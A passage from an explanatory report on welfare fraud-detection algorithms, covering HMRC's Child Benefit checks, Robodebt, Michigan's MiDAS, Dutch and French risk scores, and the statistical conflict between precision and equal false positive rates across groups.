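HMRC closed the eligible cases first. By mid-November it had automatically restored payments to the 5,327 families with evidence of employment, and parents who phoned could get their cases settled quickly. Findings of ineligibility took longer because HMRC had to wait for the deadline, which it had just extended by four weeks for everyone. About nine in ten of the 9,500 cases it closed in January and February ended in a finding of ineligibility.

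The 4.7% rate therefore used the wrong denominator, which included thousands of people whose cases were still undecided as though they had been cleared. Dividing by only the closed cases would also have given an unreliable rate, because those cases were not representative of the rest.

HMRC also overstated the number of eligible claimants because of a recording mistake. It had told MPs that 17,048 were eligible at the end of December, but the corrected figure is about 12,800. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises another letter from Marks, HMRC had included cases that it assessed for risk but never opened. HMRC's internal forecast was just as wrong in the other direction, as it still predicted in a mid-November 2025 report obtained by The Detail that about 64% of cases would prove ineligible.

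### Silence as a finding

HMRC's count of ineligible claimants includes people whose benefit it ended because they never replied. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January 2026 that in the 5,600 or so cases then open, the customer had not responded to letters or calls and so was "deemed to have left the country". Those cases became a large part of the final 9,300. HMRC's published totals do not separate claimants it showed to be abroad from those who did not reply.

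A claimant's silence is some evidence that the family has emigrated. Emigrants will not open a letter sent to their old address, and a family still in Britain has a strong reason to get in touch when its money stops, since a parent of two receives about £45 a week at 2026-27 rates. But some people move house within Britain, are put off by 73 questions or do not read English well, and nobody knows how many of the silent claimants were like that. The rollout's precision would fall from 39% to 37% if a tenth of 5,600 silent claimants were eligible, and to 27% if half were.

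Claimants have already had some findings reversed. By April 2026 HMRC had reopened 507 cases after claimants it had first decided against asked for a reconsideration. Its total of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, and Marks expected that the remaining reconsiderations might lower the rate by another percentage point.

### HMRC's case

HMRC had good reason to look at travel records, because it could previously detect a move abroad mainly when a parent had told another part of the department, and it missed those who told no one. The rollout found more than 9,000 people who HMRC decided were not entitled to the benefit. That is roughly two in five of the people flagged, compared with about one in ninety in the population they were drawn from, as the pilot suggested. HMRC puts the gross savings at £15 million from the pilot and £60 million from the first rollout.

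HMRC also stresses that officials, not software, decided to open enquiries, suspend payments and end claims. It apologised, restored payments with arrears and changed the process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, and it cites the small number of complaints as a sign that the lasting harm was limited. The amount paid is a poor measure of harm because claimants had to apply for compensation and show financial loss or distress. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited for their money on average, but it recorded more than 22,500 telephone calls from people in the rollout.

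The £60 million saving is also less certain than it looks. It comes to about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims, which is more than two and a half years of payments for a family with two children, so the estimate must cover several years of payments per claim. It also includes money withheld from eligible families whose claims HMRC ended because they did not reply. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year, and its forecast of about £350 million over five years will come down, according to Marks.

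The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying new methods but control the risks better. The Treasury Committee had called HMRC's approach cavalier, according to *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee's notice of a further parliamentary inquiry.

### The restart

HMRC began opening new enquiries under different rules in March 2026. It put the employment check back at the start and excluded people who had travelled from Northern Ireland via the Republic, parents whose absence came before the child's birth, and people who kept their entitlement under an international agreement. The Home Office added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to its search. Claimants have a month to reply before any suspension and another month afterwards before HMRC decides. They need two kinds of evidence, travel bookings and bank statements, instead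 of four, and only those who may fall under the withdrawal agreement receive the long questionnaire.

HMRC at first limited new cases to 50 a week, and a separate team checked how each one was handled. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, an improvement on 39%. But this is also an early count, with more than four-fifths of the cases undecided, and if eligible parents are again the quickest to reply, the final ineligible share will be higher.

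To recover some of the lost savings, HMRC is discussing a longer search period with the Home Office, the same change that was made by accident in the first rollout. This time it promises not to open an enquiry when the absence came before the benefit was awarded, and to avoid investigating the same person twice for the same risk.

### Housing Benefit reviews

Local councils pay Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. Under a scheme that the Department for Work and Pensions relaunched in August 2020, a risk model picks out claims for councils to review. The department's guidance to councils, *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative frequently asked questions*, calls this the HBAA risk model. During a review, the claimant has to go back over the details of the claim, which takes time even when nothing is wrong.

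The department defended the wide use of the model by citing a pilot in which two in three "high risk" claims were being paid the wrong amount. But in three years of ordinary use, about two in three high-risk claims were correct. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the data and calculated in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that councils had reviewed some 200,000 people who had done nothing wrong, at a cost of about £4.4 million. That is about £22 per unnecessary review, a small sum for the government, though it leaves out the claimants' time.

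A precision of one in three may still be much better than reviewing claims at random, but it's impossible to tell how much the model helped without knowing the share of errors among randomly chosen claims. Some of the wrong amounts must also have been honest mistakes, so fewer than a third of the flags pointed to a dishonest claimant. It is unclear why the pilot looked so much better. The easiest errors may have been found first, leaving fewer to find as claims were corrected.

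### Universal Credit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions compares its Advances Model, the risk score for Universal Credit loans, with random selection. According to its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, officials receive a mixture of requests that the model rated as high risk and requests chosen at random. They see no score and are not told that a model was involved. In 2024-25 the model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding risky requests.

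This is a fairer test than a before-and-after comparison, because the same officials judge both sets without knowing which is which. But it measures agreement with their decisions, so if an official wrongly refuses a loan that the model referred, that counts as a success for the model. The number of requests the model refers is also withheld from the record, which gives no error rate for the random group either. Without at least one of these figures, nobody outside the department can calculate the model's precision.

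Other figures in the record put a rough limit on the share of the model's flags that were right. The department paid out 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024-25 and estimates that it lost between nothing and £60 million of this to fraud and error. The top of that range is 7.5% of the money. If 7.5% of requests were also bad, three times the random rate would mean that about 22% of flags were right. The loss figure leaves out bad requests that officials stopped. If they stopped as many as they missed, the base rate would be 15% and about 45% of flags would be right. At the middle of the department's range, without that adjustment, about 11% would be right. The model may therefore be useful even if most of its flags are wrong.

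Officials rejected about 7,000 requests in three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. The department says the model had a larger effect as part of a set of controls that more than halved estimated losses on advances. Some of that reduction might come from fraudsters who stopped trying, whom a count of rejections would miss.

A wrong flag here does less harm than it did in the Child Benefit scheme because the official decides before any money goes out, so the claimant does not end up with a debt. High-risk requests that officials approve take one day longer at the median than those approved automatically, and a person whose request fails can apply again. The delay still affects people who have asked for help because they cannot wait for their first payment, and the department separately tests whether it affects some groups more than others.

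### California's frozen claims

Wrong flags did more harm in California, where the state stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims in December 2020. Many of the people affected were out of work in a pandemic and had no other income. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's lawmakers on the budget, later reported that about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate, so at most about 45% of the flags were right.

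If the other 500,000 flagged claims were all fraudulent and the software missed no fraud, the base rate among the 10 million claims it examined was 5% and the false positive rate was about 6%. That false positive rate is about six times the rate in HMRC's pilot, but precision was not much lower because fraud among California's claims was several times as common as emigration among British parents. If bad claims had been as rare in California as in HMRC's pilot, software with the same error rate would have flagged about five or six claims wrongly for every one it flagged correctly.

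The 45% is an upper limit for another reason. Some claims that the state never confirmed as legitimate may not have been fraudulent. Criminals using stolen identities had good reason to give up when the payments stopped, but unemployed workers who could not get through to the agency, or who had found a job by then, might have given up too.

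## When an estimate is treated as proof: averaged income in Australia and Michigan

HMRC's travel match and California's fraud software produced evidence, though not enough to justify stopping payments before asking questions. Officials in Australia and Michigan relied on a calculation that provided no evidence against many of the people they accused. They knew a person's earnings over a year or a quarter, but the benefit depended on earnings in a particular fortnight or week, so they divided the total evenly and treated the result as a record of actual pay. A higher base rate of fraud would not have made this calculation valid.

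### A false debt, step by step

Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on the person's income in that fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. Her contract then ends, and for the other 13 she earns nothing and claims a benefit. She correctly reports zero income each fortnight. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year.

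Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. In this example, her full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged pay | None claimed | A$50 |
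| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment is A$5,850, and the 10% penalty that Robodebt added would bring it to A$6,435. She owes nothing, and the debt appears only because the calculation moved half of her pay from the months when she had no claim to the months when she did.

A man might earn A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claim the benefit for 13 of them and report no income. He would really have been overpaid A$5,850. The tax office would hold the same annual income figure for him as for her, A$26,000, so averaging would produce the same debt for both. Among people who worked for part of the year and claimed for the rest, averaging flags the honest and the dishonest alike. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are both close to 100%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and a flag barely changes the odds that a person hid income. If 2%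 of these people had hidden income, 98% of the debts would be false. If 30% had, 70% would be false.

The annual total is better evidence about somebody who claimed all year. That person's reports cover every fortnight, so if they add up to less than the employer paid, some pay is missing from them. But the total doesn't show which fortnights the missing pay belongs to, so it can't show how much benefit was overpaid.

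In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the Australian government's senior legal adviser, said that averaging was valid only if an official had further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes from 2022 to 2023, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law.

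### Who has a steady income

Few people on benefits meet the Solicitor-General's condition. Government data for the financial years 2010-11 to 2018-19, reported in The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, show that income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of people on youth payments, about 5% of those on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, and 5 to 10% of those on Parenting Payments. Among people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their own average by over A$200 a fortnight.

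Moynihan's essay *Robodebt* points out that the assumption behind averaging is reasonable for salaried jobs but unreliable for people with changing or sporadic hours. A person on the same salary all year seldom needs a benefit, while people with seasonal work, short contracts or casual shifts claim because their pay stops and starts. The method therefore worked best for the people least likely to claim. In a study described in ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, called the method "completely flawed" and said of the unstable earnings, "we have known this for a long time".

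### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission described the older practice in its overview chapter, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Each year staff selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, asked the recipient about the discrepancy and, if that did not settle it, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the figure matched their real pay.

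Under Robodebt, the government could base a debt on the income total an employer had reported, without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. The computer divided that total over the period the employer had given to the tax office. This was often the whole financial year, even for people who had worked for only a few months, because employers did not have to give more precise dates.

The plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from the three financial years 2010-11 to 2012-13, or about 289,000 a year, more than 14 times as many as staff had been reviewing. Officials expected to recover A$1.1 billion, roughly A$1,270 per discrepancy. But staff had already worked through the most promising files for those years, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining files were weaker cases, in which a discrepancy did not necessarily mean that anyone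 had been overpaid.

After limited trials, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, as many as it had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Many had never replied. Others had logged on and correctly confirmed the employer's name and the annual figure, but nobody warned them that the computer would then average that figure. The department used the result as evidence of what they had earned each fortnight.

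In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program*. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The government had demanded an average of about A$4,000 from each of the 433,000 people in the Federal Court's figures. Official counts differ: in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, a 2023 government statement, Shorten put the number of people at 526,000 for about the same total.

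These totals measure debts that the government could not justify, so they include some people who had been overpaid, but the published figures do not show how many. The government had expected the wider package, of which Robodebt was the largest part, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. RNZ (2025) reported that the cost of repayments and compensation had reached A$2.4 billion by September 2025.

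### What officials knew before the launch

The Department of Human Services designed and ran Robodebt, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. In June 2014 officials at Human Services set out the scheme's main features in a minute and did not identify the law as an obstacle, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian law journal LSJ. Later that year Social Services asked its own lawyers, who advised that the legislation called for a person's actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff warned separately that a debt calculated this way might be wrong.

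In February 2015 Human Services sent ministers a minute recording the advice from Social Services that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet. They left out averaging, wrote that no new law was required and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, among 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio.

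The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had dropped averaging in those weeks. The number of reviews was unchanged, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. A lawful version would have required Parliament to change the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. It judged this to be serious corrupt conduct, but found too little admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct.

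The government's main defence came after the launch, when a lawyer at Social Services advised early in 2017 that an official could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had been given a chance to supply better information and had not done so. This was partly reasonable, because an agency can't let people keep money simply by ignoring its letters. But the lawyer cited no legislation or case, and averaging was hardly a last resort when the employer might still have had the payslips. Officers had the power to demand payslips from employers and had regularly used it before 2015. Doing so for hundreds of thousands of people would have taken up much of the staff time that the scheme was meant to save.

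### Michigan's version

Michigan made the same mistake over a shorter period. The state pays unemployment benefit by the week, but Gilman explains that MiDAS worked out a claimant's weekly income from total earnings over a quarter. Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. His $7,800, divided by 13, becomes $600 a week, including the seven weeks for which he truthfully reported no pay. Losing a job partway through a quarter is an ordinary reason to claim unemployment benefit, so the error could affect ordinary claimants. Bridge Michigan, a local news site, calls the practice "income spreading" and reports that the computer treated pay from occasional work in the same way.

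The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why the agency reversed 6,872 findings of fraud in a batch of cases that staff had some part in deciding. In 72% of these reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged wages over an entire quarter. The U.S. Department of Labor has since told states, in *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, that they generally may not spread wages across a quarter when they cannot assign them to a particular week.

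Michigan's reviewers reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get. A reversal on this ground means the agency had no valid proof, but some of these claimants may still have hidden earnings. The agency also agreed to obtain wage records that tie pay to a particular week, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

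At first the agency denied that its software was at fault. In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, a radio news report, the agency's representative blamed employers for sending inaccurate information and said that federal deadlines prevented the agency from waiting indefinitely for a better answer. Employers may well have sent bad records, but an accurate quarterly total can produce the same false result, as the case of the man with $7,800 shows.

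The agency did not give claimants the same freedom to estimate. Northern Express (2025) describes a woman named Martin who worked part-time while claiming benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, but she had to report her income weekly, so she divided each payment in half. Her figures differed from her employer's, which showed what she actually earned each week, and MiDAS recorded fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

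### From a mismatch to an intention

To show that a claimant committed fraud, an agency has to establish that the person had earnings in a given week, did not report them, and knew the report was false. Averaging did not establish that the person had earnings in that week. MiDAS inferred the rest from its online questionnaire, treating either a yes to one of the questions or a failure to respond as fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, according to a federal appeals court that Gilman quotes, the state made no attempt to determine whether the supposed fraud was "intentional, negligent, or simply accidental". In about 5% of the reversals in the 2017 batch, reviewers found no overpayment, so the agency had accused people of stealing money they were entitled to.

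Australia did not formally find people guilty of fraud, but it similarly treated an estimate as proof of misconduct when it added the 10% penalty. The law allowed a penalty only if the person had failed to report a change in income. Government lawyers seem to have assumed that when averaging showed a debt, the person must have failed to report. Ministers further blurred the distinction between debt and fraud in public. Moynihan quotes one of them, Alan Tudge, who warned on television that people with debts "may end up in prison".

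### Errors that a second check cannot remove

Some wrong flags come from accidents in the data, such as an airline listing a passenger who stayed at home. These accidents are scattered, and a second check against different records will usually catch them. In the example of a million claimants, the software wrongly flagged 49,000 eligible people. If a second check also wrongly flagged 5% of eligible people, independently of the first, only 2,450 of the 49,000 would remain under suspicion. A third such check would leave about 120.

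Repeated checks would not reduce the errors from averaging. An officer who checks the sum will find that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. The employer's annual statement will match the tax record, and the claimant, if asked, will agree with both. Each check confirms a true figure but does not test the false assumption that the income was spread evenly over the year. The 72% in Michigan came from cases with some staff involvement, which suggests that staff often did not correct the averaging. Only evidence about dates, such as payslips or bank statements, can expose the mistake.

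Robodebt had ordinary software faults too. It counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names, and it sometimes deleted income that people had declared. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to deal with problems people had run into, then resumed it with averaging still in place. Repairing such faults could make the program run as designed, but it would not correct a false debt caused by averaging, which was part of the design.

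A built-in error also affects the same people repeatedly. The government extended Robodebt to eight financial years. An honest claimant with a random 5% chance of a wrong flag each year would expect 0.4 wrong flags over that period. A seasonal worker who claimed every winter could have had eight. HMRC had a milder version of this problem in Northern Ireland, where a gap in the travel records led to wrong flags for many travellers who had come home through Dublin.

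Staff can repeat a built-in error just as computers can. Anderson's *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness* describes a separate Australian problem with how officials divided income between fortnights before the law changed in December 2020. The problem raised doubts about roughly 100,000 files, including 13,000 debt reviews that the agency had to pause.

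An agency can at least correct built-in errors in bulk. Once Australia accepted that averaging could not prove a debt, it could list the 470,000 debts based on averaging and cancel them together, without asking each person for payslips. Officials would have had to reopen cases one at a time to correct scattered errors.

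## Why some groups are wrongly flagged more often

A false positive rate averages over all eligible people, so it can hide large differences between them. Australia's income averaging wrongly flagged nearly everyone who worked for part of the year and claimed for the rest, but it could not produce a debt for somebody who earned nothing all year. Errors from risk scores can be just as uneven, and developers can't prevent this just by leaving nationality or sex out of the data.

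### Features that stand in for something else

Suppose a program flags 10% of eligible people whose income changes from month to month, and 1% of eligible people whose income is steady. If 40% of eligible immigrants have changing incomes, compared with 10% of other eligible people, the program wrongly flags 4.6% of the immigrants and 1.9% of the others, even though it has no data on nationality. Changing income acts here as a proxy, a feature that stands in for another because the two often occur together. Language and postcode can also be proxies for nationality, and receipt of a means-tested benefit is a very close proxy for poverty.

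An agency that deletes a proxy may lose real information, because people with changing incomes may well be overpaid more often. But even if the feature is useful, the eligible immigrants in the example are still more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare model

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to score childcare benefit applications on how likely they were to be incorrect, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

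The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality in its risk model and in searches for organised fraud. The tax authority had also unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it should have deleted in 2014. About 1.4 million people were still in those records in May 2018. The regulator called the use of nationality discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

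Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores, and described this as racial profiling. Officials who reviewed a claim weren't told why the model had flagged it. Amnesty also criticised the model for adjusting itself to past results without meaningful human oversight.

Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, since a foreign parent must live in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the allowance. But an official can check this by looking up the parent's residence permit, while a higher score for all foreigners doesn't show whether any particular parent is entitled. The model also doesn't explain the whole scandal. It only selected claims for review. A separate fraud team went after entire childcare agencies and their clients, and the repayment rules turned small mistakes into very large debts.

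### Learning from uneven investigations

Training a model on past investigations also trains it on the investigators' choices about whom to check. Suppose that 5% of the people in each of two groups are overpaid. Officials checked 1,000 members of the first group at random and found 50 overpayments. In the second group they checked only 100 people, all after tip-offs, and found 40. Even if every recorded outcome is accurate, the model will wrongly give the second group much higher scores, because the overpayment rate in the training data is 5% for the first group and 40% for the second.

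The city of Rotterdam trained a model on 12,707 past investigations and used it to score about 30,000 people on welfare each year until it suspended the model in 2021. Most governments refuse to release such models, but the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and its training data for *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 inputs, some of them caseworkers' subjective judgements. By changing the inputs, the reporters found that a person's risk score rose if they were a woman, had children or spoke poor Dutch, which is an obvious proxy for being an immigrant.

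The reporters' method shows how the score responds to each input, but not whether mothers or people with poor Dutch in Rotterdam were overpaid more often. The city couldn't learn that from its training data either, because there is little reason to think the people it had investigated were typical of everyone on welfare.

### How a small difference grows

When an agency uses the results of its checks to decide whom to check next, a chance difference in how often it checks each group can sustain itself. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 10,000 members, and 5% of each are overpaid. The agency can make 1,000 checks a year, and every check is accurate. In the first year it happens to check 600 people in A and 400 in B, chosen at random within each group. Each year after that, it moves 100 checks to the group where it found more overpayments the year before.

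| Year | Checks in A | Checks in B | Overpaid found in A | Overpaid found in B | Eligible people checked in A | Eligible people checked in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 30 | 20 | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 35 | 15 | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 40 | 10 | 8% | 2% |
| 4 | 900 | 100 | 45 | 5 | 9% | 1% |

After four years the agency has found 150 overpaid people in A and 50 in B, so A appears three times as risky in its files. By then, an eligible member of A is nine times as likely to be checked as an eligible member of B. A more cautious agency might divide its checks in proportion to the overpayments found. The split would then stay at 600 and 400, so the difference would neither grow nor be corrected.

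The mistake is to divide the overpayments found by the size of the group instead of by the number of checks. In every year and in both groups, 5% of checks found an overpayment. A developer makes the same mistake by training a model on all claimants and treating the unchecked ones as correctly paid. Dividing by checks gives a fair comparison here only because the agency picked people at random within each group. If it had checked B only after tip-offs, dividing by checks would have made B look worse.

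### SyRI and the 2020 judgment

An agency can also cause some groups to be wrongly flagged more often by choosing where to run its software. The Dutch system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) combined records from the tax authority, municipalities, benefit agencies and other bodies to produce "risk notifications" about people worth investigating. The state told a court that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. However accurate the model was, anyone it wrongly flagged would have been connected with those districts.

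Six organisations, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and a large trade union, took the state to court. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, the government kept the risk model and the algorithm secret, even from Parliament, arguing that fraudsters could use the details to avoid detection. It had published only a few examples of risk indicators. One was a sharp rise in a person's bank balance within a year, and another was owning several garages and having owned several vehicles.

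In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled the SyRI legislation unlawful. The legislation allowed the state to combine 17 categories of data, and the court held that the law did not fairly balance fraud detection against the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. They dismissed the claimants' other claims.

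The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It saw a risk that the system would make connections based on prejudice against poorer people or people with a migration background, but the state had disclosed too little for anyone to check. It also left open whether a risk notification counted as an automated decision under EU data protection law. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the ruling is important for transparency but offers little guidance on automated fraud detection in general, because the court limited it to the circumstances of the case. The judgment therefore did not end the use of risk scores in the Netherlands, and Rotterdam kept using its own until the following year.

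### The French score

France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, has avoided some of these problems. It pays benefits to 13.8 million households and scores them every month. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the developers trained the current model, in use since January 2026, on 12,000 files the agency had picked at random and checked. They also froze the model for several years, so the results of new checks can't feed back into it. They left out sex, address, earlier investigations and nationality, even though foreigners face special conditions that can lead to overpayments.

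The random checks give a rare view of true base rates. The model looks for overpayments that total at least €600 and last at least six months, and 18% of the sampled households had one. The rate varied widely:

| Household | Share with a long, large overpayment |
|---|---|
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 4% |
| Both partners working | 8% |
| No income | 15% |
| Income below 40% of the minimum wage | 26% |
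| More than €250 a month from the in-work benefit | 42% |

Uneven checking cannot explain these differences. People on the in-work benefit had to report many kinds of income every three months, and those with low, changing wages had more chances to get a figure wrong than those with no wages. Few of them seem to have been dishonest. In 2024, when Cnaf still used its previous model, 7% of the checks prompted by the score found fraud.

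Part of the difference comes from how Cnaf defined a bad case. Suppose two households are each overpaid by 10%. One receives €1,400 a month, and its overpayments pass the €600 threshold within five months. The other receives €200 a month and would be overpaid by €480 over the two years that a normal check covers, so it never counts as a bad case. Cnaf acknowledges that larger benefits mechanically raise the risk. A model with this target will direct inspectors to families who depend heavily on benefits, even if they make no more mistakes than others. Cnaf can defend the target because it recovers more money, but the target is a choice about whom to inspect as well as a technical setting.

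Fifteen organisations led by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, challenged the score in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that ten more had joined them by January 2026 and that the national ombudsman had told the court that the score was discriminatory. The claimants rely on an internal Cnaf study covering all recipients in 2024. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief in the case, the study found that recipients of several benefits, including an allowance for disabled children, were over-represented among the top 5% of scores under both the old and new models.

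Cnaf told the court that the study was not reliable or significant. It also argued that the score uses facts officials need to calculate benefits, and that any other way of choosing cases would put pressure on different groups. La Quadrature du Net answers that needing a fact to calculate someone's benefits does not make it a lawful reason to investigate them. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether Cnaf can justify the difference by its aim of finding overpayments. The court had not ruled by early 2026, and the claimants expected a public hearing that spring.

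### Age and nationality in the British advances model

In July 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions published a fairness assessment of its Advances Model, which scores requests for Universal Credit loans. The department compared groups by how often the model flagged their requests and how often officials then refused the flagged requests. It counts a refusal as a correct flag. The reference groups were people aged 35 to 44 for age and UK nationals for nationality.

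| Group | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 1.13 times | 1.22 times |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 times | 0.23 times |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |

People over 65 can receive Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the data, so the figure of 49 is unreliable. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were right only about half as often, so the rate of wrong flags per request must have been at least 2.8 times as high.

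Age was the only protected characteristic (a trait on which British equality law forbids discrimination) that the department could test. It could calculate age because every claimant gives a date of birth. Claimants may decline to answer questions on ethnicity, disability and religion, and the department analyses the answers only when at least 70% of people have given one. Fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had answered. The department also tested nationality, which it said is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 defines race as including nationality. These results do not show whether the model wrongly flags more people of a particular ethnic group.

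The department argues that flagging groups at different rates need not be unfair, because the risk of fraud also differs between groups. It adds that fraudsters lie about who they are, so their requests may resemble honest ones from a particular group. For example, if a gang invents many young single claimants, the model will also flag real young single claimants, even though they are no less honest than others. The department therefore accepts flagging a group more often when those flags are also right more often, as they were for people under 35. It conceded that the results for older people and non-UK nationals did not meet this test and promised to retrain the model. It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, mainly because an official decides every case and the delay is short.

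The reply is reasonable in principle but hard to verify, because the figures cover only people the model flagged. A breakdown by group of officials' decisions on the randomly chosen low-risk requests would show whether risk differs between groups, but the department has not published one.

### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

The result for non-UK nationals can look fair or unfair depending on the measure. A flag was about as likely to be right for them as for UK nationals, so officials had no reason to treat flags on the two groups differently. But their requests were wrongly flagged about 2.3 times as often. The same disagreement arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that sold it replied that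 the label was about equally accurate for both groups.

Both sides were right about their figures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two measures conflict, by rearranging the formula for precision. If *b* is a group's base rate, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the precision, then:

*f* = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p* × *s*

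If two groups have the same precision and the same sensitivity, only the base rate on the right side of the equation can differ. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate, unless the test never flags an eligible person, in which case *p* is 1 and *f* is zero for everyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have not yet been cut into flagged and unflagged. Their conditions were that a score mean the same probability in each group, and that the average score be equal across groups, both for people who turn out to be good cases and for those who turn out to be bad ones. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the prediction is perfect.

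Suppose 2% of one group and 4% of another are ineligible, and software catches 90% of the ineligible people in both.

| What the agency makes equal | Group with a 2% base rate | Group with a 4% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, 5% in both | Precision 27% | Precision 43% |
| Precision, 50% in both | False positive rate 1.8% | False positive rate 3.8% |

If precision is equal, honest members of the second group are twice as likely to be investigated, because a larger share of their group is ineligible. If false positive rates are equal, honest people in both groups run the same risk, but a flag is weaker evidence against a member of the first group, so officials who treat all flags alike will be too hard on its members.

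The conflict exists only if the base rates really differ. An agency that has measured them by random checks, as Cnaf has for income, can claim that they do. If an agency has only the results of targeted checks, its choice of whom to check may have created the apparent difference.

### What an agency can choose

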